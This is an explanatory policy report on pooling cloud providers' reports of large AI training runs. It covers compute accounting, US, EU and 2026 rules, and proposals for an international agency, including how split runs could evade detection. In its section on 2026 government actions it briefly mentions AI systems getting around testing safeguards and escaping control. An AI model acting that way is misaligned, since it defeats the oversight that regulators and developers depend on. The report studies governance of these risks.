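# Pooling cloud providers' reports of AI training runs in an international agency

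## What do cloud providers know about training runs, and who is told?

Developers build a large AI model in a *training run*. Thousands of specialized chips process an enormous body of data for days or months, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts that data well. The processing power a run uses is called *compute*. Engineers measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and lawmakers have set thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to identify the largest runs. Buying enough chips for such a run is expensive, so many developers rent them from a *compute provider*, usually a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

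Cloud providers know which customers use enough chips, for long enough, to train the largest AI models. Several researchers have proposed that providers report this use to their national authorities, which would pass the reports to an international body that could compare them. The scheme's value depends first on what providers record and whether any government requires them to disclose it.

These proposals are modelled on the *know-your-customer check* in banking, which requires a bank to establish who a client is, and who ultimately owns a client company, before it opens an account. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed the same duty for American compute providers, who at that time could rent out advanced chips without verifying anyone's identity. They worried that US export controls stopped Chinese companies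 from buying the best chips but not from renting them, and that the government had no independent way to find out which American companies were building the most capable models.

They argued against a blanket ban on rentals to Chinese customers because a provider can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country. Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it as training methods improve. Above the threshold, providers would check identities, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers who match a "high-risk" profile supplied by the government. The Commerce Department would build up the staff to run the scheme, and the United States would press other countries to adopt matching rules. A pooling scheme would need broader reporting. If providers report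 only customers who already look suspicious, an authority never learns about a large customer who looks ordinary but whose use proves important when compared with a report from elsewhere.

### What is in the records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) covers four kinds of data that cloud providers collect. It is based on the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and on interviews with six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Nobody audited the providers' systems, so the findings rest on what companies say they hold.

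Cloud providers' records of who their customers are can include legal names, email addresses, phone numbers, card and bank details, tax numbers, sometimes a government identity document, and the internet addresses, devices and time zones from which people log in. Customers can fake much of this, and not every provider collects all of it. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, reports that, according to commenters, providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally ask for an email address and a means of payment. For the handful of customers who rent at the largest scale, Heim and colleagues suggest using the more intrusive checks that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a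 company's *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls it.

Billing records show which machines a customer had and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter. The provider allocates the machines itself and wants to be paid for them.

Providers also take measurements across the *cluster*, the group of linked machines that runs a customer's job. They track power consumption and the traffic between machines because they need this data to maintain the equipment. Only some providers collect the fourth kind of data, which comes from inside individual machines and shows how busy each chip's processing cores are and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. A customer can distort the cluster and chip measurements by rewriting its software, but this will probably make the job run slower. Undistorted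 measurements help to distinguish training from other heavy uses of chips.

Cloud providers do not normally see the code, training data or settings of a run. They design their services that way, and their terms of service generally let them look at customer data only to keep the cluster working or when the law compels them to. So a provider cannot tell what data a model is learning from, how its designers have structured it, or whether they have tested it for dangerous abilities. A "trusted execution environment", a sealed area within a chip, might get around this by letting a customer prove a particular fact about its software without exposing the rest. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such methods for this purpose in commercial data centers.

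Some leading developers run their own data centers or belong to the same company as the provider, so no outside firm measures how much computing they use. Unless the rules cover this in-house use, provider reports would also miss some of the largest training runs. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover it. Egan and Heim do too, but they treat it as a question for further work.

### From rented chips to FLOP

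Billing records count chips and hours, while the legal thresholds count operations. The conversion, which Heim and colleagues call *compute accounting*, is a multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed in use × time in seconds

The provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer used and for how long. The manufacturer's data sheet lists the chips' peak speed. The provider has to assume or measure only *utilization*, the share of peak speed in use, which is below 100% because chips spend part of every second waiting for data from memory or from one another. A provider that monitors how busy its chips are can use those readings instead of an assumption. Other providers can roughly estimate utilization from power consumption, although power does not rise in proportion to work done.

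Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer who would need about 60,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then standard for training, to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilization. That figure looks too high. Nvidia rates the faster version of the H100, which large clusters use, at about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. (Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, but only for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them.) At 34% utilization, one chip does about 336 trillion operations a second, or 2.6 × 10^21 over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). Dividing 10^26 by that gives roughly 38,000 chips.

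To arrive at 60,000 one has to assume a peak of about 630 trillion operations a second, or else the full 989 trillion with utilization nearer 22%. The result moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Peak speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | Utilization | H100s needed for 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 989 (faster version, 16-bit numbers) | 34% | about 38,000 |
| 989 (faster version, 16-bit numbers) | 40% | about 32,500 |
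| 756 (slower plug-in card, 16-bit numbers) | 34% | about 50,000 |
| 1,979 (faster version, 8-bit numbers) | 34% | about 19,000 |

All four rows assume that every chip works on one run for the whole 90 days, with no time lost to breakdowns. Doubling the time halves the number of chips needed. The H100 dates from 2022, and a developer with newer chips needs fewer.

If an authority took the 60,000 figure and required providers to report any customer who rents that many H100s for three months, a customer with 40,000 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time without being reported. A *filing threshold*, the level of use above which a provider must report, is safer if set in operations, or in chip-hours with a cautious utilization figure. On the central assumptions above, 10^26 FLOP takes about 83 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, that costs about $165 million,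 so very few customers of any provider would come near it.

Even with better measurement, the calculation gives only a customer's total compute, which may have gone to one enormous run, twenty small ones, or serving a finished model to the public. The total is therefore an upper limit on the size of any single run. Heim and colleagues advise providers to record the rate of use as well, because a customer who splits a model's training between two companies may stay under the threshold for total compute at each but still be detectable from the rate.

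### What the United States proposed in 2024

The most detailed official attempt to have cloud providers report training runs is the American proposal of January 2024, which was based on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, added that the companies should report when a foreign customer trains a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

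Under the draft, a provider would file within 15 days of a transaction that results, or could result, in such a run, or within 15 days of learning of one. A signed agreement could be enough, so the report might arrive before training began. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the requirement broad. In one of its examples, a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company would have to report if it has reason to believe that the developer will spend the credits on a large run. In another example, a run starts out too small to report and then grows. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would report to their American supplier, which would forward the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction.

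About the customer, the report would give:

- name, address, and ultimate beneficial owner
- means of payment, down to card, account or cryptocurrency wallet numbers
- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with dates and times
- the places from which the training request came

The report on a training run would include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, the customer's arrangements for protecting the finished model from theft, and any security breaches in the previous four years that exposed a model or its source code.

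A provider could fill in nearly all the customer fields on the list from its own files, if it had done proper identity checks, and could work out the number of operations from its bills. It would have to ask the customer about security practices, past breaches and probably the planned end date, and could do little to check the answers. The draft has no field for whether the customer is also training with another provider. It also covers only foreign customers, so an American company renting from an American provider would not be reported. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the duty to domestic customers for that reason.

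President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training-run reports. The identity checks still had a legal basis in Order 13984, a separate order from his first term. The Bureau had not finished either part. The text was still a proposal when a policy database collected it in March 2025 as the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, and it appears to have been neither finalized nor formally withdrawn by December 2026.

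### The American rules of 2026

The Commerce Department has since addressed cloud customers again, through export controls. In January 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms on which the department considers licenses to sell certain chips to China. One condition, in the text filed with the Federal Register, is that the buyer runs rigorous know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips.

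A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is aimed at the rental gap that Egan and Heim described three years earlier. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centers that already provide such service have 90 days to obtain a license, and the Bureau adds together the capacity of sites that share work over a network.

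The Bureau set the threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 34% utilization, that many chips would need more than twelve years to perform 10^26 operations. The Bureau is therefore controlling access to quite modest capacity, and a customer can exceed the threshold without training anything.

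The rule produces information about customers, but most of it stays with private companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters should obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns the customers. Suppliers must also ask whether any customers come from the restricted countries and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

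The government receives less information. It receives license applications and, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), notices from companies that use an exception for recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos. It also receives reports on chips that go to US-headquartered companies in five countries with a high risk of smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Law firms disagree about who files these reports. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the recipient must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster assigns the reporting to whoever exports or transfers the chips.

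None of these filings describes a training run. If a French developer rents 40,000 chips in Norway for three months, the rule, as the law firms describe it, does not require the data center to tell the Bureau how many operations the developer performed or when it started training. The text may still change, since the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Europe, and the international level

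The European Union does collect notifications about large training runs, but from developers rather than cloud providers. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The duty has applied since August 2025. The Act calls such a company a "provider", meaning the firm that develops the model and puts it on the market. A cloud company that only rents out the chips has no matching duty. On the assumptions used above, about 3,800 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so the European threshold covers far more runs than the American one would have.

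A developer's notification can contain much that no cloud company knows, but the developer has a reason to stay silent. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues complained in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that governments had to rely on whatever developers chose to volunteer. The AI Act now requires developers to report part of this information, but the Commission receives no routine report from the cloud company to compare with the developer's figure.

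No international body appears to receive cloud providers' reports of AI training runs. The European Commission comes closest, as a single office that receives notifications under a law binding 27 countries, but these come from developers, not cloud providers. The United States, where several of the largest cloud companies have their headquarters, drafted a reporting requirement for providers but did not bring it into force. Governments that wanted to pool such reports would first have to require providers to file them.

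## What has been proposed for collecting these reports internationally?

Researchers have been designing international arrangements since 2023, without waiting for national reporting rules. The designs differ in who files a report, what it contains, who receives it, when it is due and what the recipient may do with it, and most leave at least one of these points open. None fully describes a system in which providers report to national authorities, which then pass the customer records to an international body.

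Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, made the most direct case for pooling. At the AI Seoul Summit, a government conference on AI safety held in May 2024, he called for an international regime under which both AI developers and compute providers would report, according to the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). Such a regime would help catch developers who divide a training run among several providers or countries to avoid scrutiny at home. In a *split run* like this, each authority sees only a part, which may be too small to attract attention. With reports from both sides, an authority could also check a developer's figures against a provider's, which the European Commission cannot do now.

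One obstacle Trager named is that cloud customers expect confidentiality. He suggested that providers report only metadata where possible, such as a computing job's size and duration, but not its content. He also pointed to privacy-preserving techniques and to the technical and legal methods that help providers detect crimes such as unauthorized cryptocurrency mining. Leaving out a run's content should be easy, since providers do not normally see it. The customer's name is harder to leave out, because an authority comparing reports from two countries needs a way to tell when they concern the same company.

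The other obstacle is national security, for which Trager thought states might need exceptions. These exceptions could damage the regime more than the privacy measures could. If a state may withhold reports on military or intelligence work without saying so, the absence of a report no longer shows that nobody trained a model there. The initiative's summary of the speech mentions no limits on the exceptions. It also doesn't specify who would receive the reports, when they would be due, or what the recipient could do with them.

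The summary refers readers to an Oxford paper on whether such a regime is needed and feasible, but doesn't give its title. It may be *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Trager and others, which the initiative hosts on its website. But that paper is mostly about what providers can record, verify and enforce, and much less about how an international body would work.

### Reports sent directly by companies

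*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, written by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, for Italy's 2024 presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies, proposed an International Compute Governance Consortium. The consortium would be open to all countries, governed jointly by its members, and responsible for keeping a Global Compute Registry. Anyone who owns a large computing cluster in a member state would report its location and capacity directly to the consortium, rather than through national authorities. Owners would also report any later change of ownership, especially a transfer to a country outside the consortium.

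Owners would also report when they gave anyone else access to a cluster. They would verify the user's identity and state the type of use, such as training a general or a specialized model, and its foreseen applications and risks. The consortium would publish an annual report on the world's stock of compute and use the data to write standards for its responsible use. It could not stop a training run, but the think tank suggests that the registry could prepare the way for a later organization that controls access to compute.

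The plan sets no filing deadline and no size threshold for a "large" cluster. The registry would record each cluster's capacity and its users' identities, but the plan does not require owners to report how much compute each user consumed. This would make split runs harder to find, because an analyst could see that one company was training models in Norway and Japan but could not add up the compute it used in each. The duty to describe the type of use applies when an owner gives access to somebody else, so a company training a model on its own chips would have to register the chips but, as the plan is worded, not the run.

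Registers of chips are even more limited in this respect. *OHGOOD*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, would set up an international non-profit body to record AI chips and their owners. Such a register would show who has the means to carry out a large run, but not whether anyone has done so, and a developer who rents its chips would not appear as an owner.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that comes closer to the provider reports Heim and colleagues had in mind. Cloud providers would check their customers' identities and report how much compute each customer used, "to the best of their ability", to "a designated authority". The treaty would set a compute threshold above which government AI safety institutes would audit a model during development. If the institutes found the model's risks unacceptable, member states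 would have to make the developer pause. The providers' reports would help regulators find developers who had crossed the threshold without submitting to an audit.

Scholefield and colleagues do not specify whether the designated authority is national or international, or when a report is due. The rest of the treaty suggests a national one, since it leaves enforcement to member states and mentions an international institution only as a possible inspector. They also urge countries to impose customer checks and reporting duties without waiting for a treaty. If every country did so and kept the reports to itself, each would learn a good deal about the runs on its own territory, but nobody would compare reports across countries.

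### Reports that pass through governments

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Belfield's agency would develop safety standards, monitor compliance with them and help member countries share the benefits of AI (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

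Belfield's plan starts with national rules. President Biden's order required American companies to give notice of large data centers, training runs and foreign cloud jobs. Belfield would add continuous usage reports, detailed but anonymized, for auditors of the largest data centers. One method he mentions is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the calculation. If auditors found a large run that broke the rules, the government would halt it and could punish the developer and the data center.

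The international part would grow in stages. National safety institutes would build secure systems for sharing information, including when a named company expects to start training. The agency would begin monitoring by checking the documents that companies had promised to publish against national rules and auditors' findings. It would then test remote checks on chips and, much later, inspections of data centers. Under a parallel agreement on chip exports, states would "collect and share some limited, aggregated information" about data centers and cloud jobs in their territory. The idea draws on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), co-written by Belfield, which recommends that cloud providers report large compute use to regulators.

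Anonymizing and aggregating the records makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it would also make split runs harder to find. If Japan tells Canada only how many large jobs its data centers ran last year, Canada cannot discover that a customer of its own data centers was behind two of them. Belfield's main purpose was to let each government make sure that no undeclared run took place in its own data centers, and anonymous records may be enough for that. He gives no timetable for the exchanges. He suggests that working groups of company and government experts first discuss what data centers should report and how states could share it.

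Belfield's plan does give states a reason to join, because members of the export agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country could not escape this pressure for long by stockpiling chips, since they go out of date within a few years.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft is meant to stop the development of AI that greatly surpasses humans. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Before training starts, member states would report their own runs, and those of any company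 or person in their jurisdiction, to a Coalition Technical Body.

Each report would have to include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body's staff would examine the code and data under supervision, at the training site or through a secure system. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The technical body could then watch the run, demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. It would pass information about declared runs to the American and Chinese governments for their own checks, but not automatically to other members.

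Cloud providers could supply little of this information, so a state would need to get most of its report from the developer. The state could still use provider reports to find developers who had not come forward, but the draft relies mainly on tracking chips and moving them into monitored facilities to do that.

A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would produce a great many reports. On the assumptions used earlier for H100 chips, a run of that size takes about 8,300 chip-hours and costs around $16,500. The European threshold for notification is a thousand times higher. But a low threshold makes it difficult to avoid reporting by splitting a run. A developer would have to cut a run of 10^24 FLOP into at least a hundred pieces to keep each one below 10^22.

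The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a cluster would need nearly six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it would be hard to use one to evade the main ban. But it would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about three weeks. In seven months it would pass 10^23 FLOP, above which the draft bans further training of existing models. To learn of runs of that size, the technical body would depend on developers' honesty or on other intelligence. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

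Proposals for international agreements generally set lower compute thresholds than national laws do. A review by Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, the highest of which equals the European AI Act's. An agency that adopted one of the lower thresholds would oversee work by universities and small companies as well as by the largest developers.

### Certifying countries instead of collecting data

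In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and different colleagues had proposed an International AI Organization that would instead certify whether a country's rules and enforcement met international standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Within each country, according to Scholefield and colleagues, developers would need a license to train models above 10^24 FLOP, and compute providers could refuse to serve unlicensed firms.

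Belfield compares this organization with the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. These bodies deal mainly with jurisdictions, whereas the agency he proposes, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor individual firms and facilities and perhaps inspect them. He regards the two models as points on a spectrum.

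Under this approach, a state would report on itself. The organization would check what the law requires, whether the regulator has enough staff and how it treats companies that break the rules. It might look at a few cases to see whether the system works, but it would not need a permanent collection of company data. That would remove most of the confidentiality problem Trager raised in Seoul a year later, and states would not have to choose a foreign institution to trust with their companies' secrets.

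The organization would also be unable to find a training run split between countries. Two certified countries could each apply their rules perfectly to half of the run without either one detecting the whole run. Certification could help indirectly if one of the standards required a country to collect provider reports and answer other countries' questions about them. Trager's two proposals would then complement each other, with national authorities comparing the records and the international organization checking that they did so.

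### What governments did in 2026

Support for an international AI institution grew in 2026, including among companies it would oversee. In June, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, called for an organization through which the world could coordinate action, including slowing the development of the most advanced models. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, the rival developer Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before. Any coordinated slowdown would require checking who was still training, and cloud providers' reports could help with that.

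China's World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July, is a standing body, but it does not appear to have a mandate to collect reports on compute use. In proposing it a year earlier, the Chinese government spoke of joint innovation, wider access for developing countries and cooperation on governance.

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the United Nations in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards. The Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders behind the appeal, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. The United States, China and Britain were not on the list.

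The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could write standards, "enable verification" and convene governments once models reach certain levels of ability, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the idea the same day (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026), but the appeal is not binding and does not create an agency.

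The appeal asks governments to share reports, but only about serious safety incidents. It bases action on what a model can do, whereas a cloud provider can measure only how much compute went into the model. The appeal's closest reference to provider reports is the word "verification", which could come to include them if governments ever negotiate the details.

A French-led declaration followed in November. According to Global News, the signatories included Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. They promised early warnings of serious cyber incidents and of AI systems escaping control. They also planned a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers could compare models. None of the commitments Global News describes concerns customers' use of compute, although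 Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers. The declaration is voluntary, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News it would fail without regulators to follow it up.

### The case against a new body

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have argued that governments do not agree about the danger of AI, whereas they did agree about the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957. Belfield replied that the leading states already accepted that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models would supply better evidence. Events in 2026 partly support him. More than twenty leaders now want to explore creating an institution, but the two countries with the most advanced AI industries did not join them.

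Another objection is that inspectors can count uranium but not software, which anyone can copy. Belfield answered that training is a physical process, though the finished model may be intangible. He expected that by 2030 the largest runs could need tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent, and five gigawatts of electricity. This is a good answer for provider reports, which describe that physical process, but it holds only as long as the most capable models need enormous clusters. Belfield acknowledged that more efficient algorithms, or better methods of training across distant sites, would weaken his case.

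Some researchers doubt that states could negotiate a treaty or set up an institution soon enough to be useful. Scholefield and colleagues attribute this view to Klein and Patrick and to Roberts and colleagues, who point to geopolitical rivalry, the different approaches of the United States, China and the European Union, and slow ratification. They would instead strengthen the existing mix of UN bodies, standards organizations, summits and safety institutes. Belfield replies that institutions can start small. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. States could also sign a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad aims and leaves the details to later protocols, one of which might cover compute reports.

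The IAEA took thirteen years to reach its first full inspection agreement. If an AI agency were as slow, the chips and training methods it was designed to monitor would be long out of date by then. Existing authorities could start a modest exchange of reports sooner, and the arguments for pooling reports do not depend on creating a new organization.

Membership is a harder problem. Scholefield and colleagues consider both the United States and China essential to a treaty, and Scher and colleagues would give both a veto. Belfield thought an agency of American allies more likely, because of hostility between the two countries, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of Chinese espionage. Without China, the agency would miss runs in Chinese data centers, but if China joined, the agency would have to persuade American companies that their customer records were safe. *Computing Power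 and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that even individual employees moving between a regulator and competing firms, or between countries, could have serious commercial and security consequences.

An allied pool would be least useful to the United States, the country with the most to contribute. According to the same work, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the data centers outside China that can train large models. Reports from so few companies would be easy to collect, but Washington could require them by itself and would then hold most of what the pool could contain. Its allies, who see only fragments, would gain the most from pooling. None of the proposals explains what the United States would receive in return for its reports. Belfield's chip agreement gives other countries a reason to cooperate with Washington, but Washington already has the chips.

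### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who reports | What | To whom | When | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager's reporting regime (2024) | Developers and compute providers | Metadata where possible, with possible national-security exceptions | Not specified | Not specified | Detect split runs; no powers specified |
| Global Compute Registry, Centre for Future Generations | Owners of large clusters | Location, capacity, transfers, users' verified identity and type of use | An international consortium | Not specified | Publish totals and write standards |
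| International AI Agency and chip agreement, Belfield | Companies to governments, then governments to one another | Notices of large runs and foreign cloud jobs; anonymized usage reports for auditors; aggregated data between states | National authorities and auditors, other member states, later the agency | Before the largest runs; usage reports continuously | Governments halt runs that break the rules; the agency monitors compliance, on which chip imports depend |
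| Draft agreement, Scher and colleagues | States | Code, data and estimated FLOP of every run above 10^22 | Coalition Technical Body, which informs the United States and China | Before the run | Refuse, monitor or pause a run |
| Conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | Cloud providers | Compute consumed by each customer | "A designated authority", probably national | Not specified | Find developers above the threshold; safety institutes audit them and states enforce pauses |
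| Certification of countries, Trager and colleagues (2023) | States | Their own rules and enforcement | International AI Organization | Not specified | Grant or refuse certification, with consequences for trade |

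## Would pooled reports reveal a training run split across countries?

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Trager argued for pooling on the grounds that it would expose developers who divide a training run among providers and countries. Whether it would do so depends first on the amount of computing involved. Suppose the law covers training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the *run threshold*, and a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer rents chips from a different provider in each of three countries and does a third of the work, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, in each. On the assumptions used earlier for H100 chips (34% utilization, 90 days), that takes about 15,300 chips per country.

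If providers have to report only customers who use more than 10^26 FLOP, none of the three providers files a report, and the international body has nothing to compare. If they have to report use above 10^25, all three file, and the reported use adds up to 1.2 × 10^26. The body's analysts can see that the total exceeds the run threshold, provided they recognize the three customers as one.

### Where the filing threshold must lie

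A developer avoids reporting if every part of the run stays below the filing threshold. Splitting the example run in half is enough to hide it when the threshold is 10^26, but a threshold of 10^25 would require at least a dozen parts. The filing threshold should therefore be no higher than the run threshold divided by the number of providers a developer could realistically use. That gives 3.3 × 10^25 for three providers and 10^25 for ten.

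In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support the training of the most advanced models. Heim and colleagues also reason from the small number of providers. Because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of a next-generation run below a threshold set just above today's models.

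That argument works for runs far above the threshold, but not for a run of 1.2 × 10^26, which fits under a limit of 10^26 when split in two. If the filing threshold were a tenth of the run threshold, a developer would have to split any run the law covers among at least ten providers to avoid a filing. Ten may still be too few to make evasion difficult, because companies that could never host a whole frontier run may be able to host a tenth of one.

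Equal parts are also the easy case for the analysts. Suppose a run of 1.1 × 10^26 consists of 9.2 × 10^25 in one country and 9 × 10^24 in each of two others. With a filing threshold of 10^25, only the first provider files, and its figure is below the run threshold. Analysts can allow for such gaps by asking questions before the reported total reaches 10^26. If a developer uses at most *k* providers, no more than *k* − 1 parts can go unreported once one provider has filed, and each of those parts is smaller than the filing threshold. For any run above the run threshold, the reports must then add up to more than:

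run threshold − (*k* − 1) × filing threshold

With three providers and a filing threshold of 10^25, analysts should look at any customer whose reports add up to more than 8 × 10^25. With ten providers, that figure drops to 10^25, so the total no longer helps analysts choose which reports to examine. Lowering the filing threshold to 10^24 would raise the figure for ten providers to 9.1 × 10^25. A lower threshold brings in more reports but leaves less compute unreported.

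The rule also needs a counting period. If the count restarts every three months, a slow run may never reach the filing threshold. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will want to finish within about 18 months, although most runs take about 100 days. They consider a method good enough if it forces an evader to take three years or more, by which time other developers will have moved ahead. If their 18-month assumption is right, providers should keep a running total for the previous 18 months.

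Providers should also add up each customer's use across all their sites. Heim and colleagues think a provider can fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centers, because it sees all of them. If it tells each national authority only about the machines in that country, the international agency has to reassemble a total that the provider already had.

### One customer, perhaps several runs

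The sum of three linked reports, like a single provider's figure, is only an upper limit on the size of any one run, because the chips may have done several jobs. A total of 1.2 × 10^26 therefore does not prove that the developer carried out a run of that size. But a developer whose total is 6 × 10^25 cannot have carried out a run of 10^26, provided that everyone who supplied it with chips reported.

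Analysts trying to match the parts of a split training run need to know how the developer might have divided the work. It could train the model with one provider for a month, then move the partly trained model to another provider and continue. Or it could train at all the sites at once, with the sites regularly exchanging updates to the model. Seferis and Fist consider the first method the simplest and most economical, because the technical work hardly changes. Researchers have tested the second method mainly on small models, and Seferis and Fist say it is unknown how well it would work at the largest scale.

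The dates in the reports are a first clue that rentals in different countries belong to the same training run. Each rental ends at about the time the next begins if the developer trains in one country after another, while the rentals overlap if it trains in several countries at once.

The rate of use helps most in detecting successive training. To complete the example run in 90 days, the developer would need about 46,000 H100s from each provider for 30 days. Each provider would count only 4 × 10^25 FLOP but could see that, at that rate, the customer would pass 10^26 FLOP within three months. In parallel training, each provider supplies only a third of the chips, so the rate looks unremarkable until someone adds the three providers' figures together.

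Chip types are weaker evidence of a split run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that every step of a large run waits for the slowest chip. A developer training at several sites at once therefore has a reason to rent the same chips everywhere. But so many customers want the same few chip models that a match is weak evidence by itself. A mismatch is also weak evidence against a split run, since a developer could change chips when moving from one provider to another.

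Data traffic between the sites is the closest thing to direct evidence of a split run. Cloud companies measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. Heim and colleagues suggest that the amount, timing and destination of this traffic could show whether machines elsewhere took part in a run. They expect an ordinary large run to exchange little data with machines outside its cluster, so steady traffic between two training clusters would stand out.

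*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also proposes checking data volumes and the internet addresses a cluster contacts, but says this would likely be difficult unless providers share information. It says newer training methods need less communication between sites, and developers could probably disguise the remaining traffic. If a developer trains a model at one site and then continues at another, the only large transfer may be the partly trained model. A customer switching to a cheaper provider would produce the same kind of transfer.

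The provider could also ask whether the customer is training elsewhere. The American draft of 2024 left this question out, but adding it would take almost no effort. Heim and colleagues recommend collecting statements about what large customers intend to do and comparing them with technical measurements. An honest answer would let the agency link the reports immediately. Investigators could try to disprove a false answer, and the law could make giving one an offense in itself.

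Checking such a statement is partly a technical problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates whether the electric current supplied to a chip fits the work its user has declared. Such a check could expose a customer who claims to be serving a model while training one, but it could not show that the training continues in another country.

### Recognizing training

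Analysts could set aside many reports if providers could say which customers were training models and which were serving them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that detecting split runs depends on making this distinction. If a developer can pass off each part of a run as something other than training, no provider will know to report a training job.

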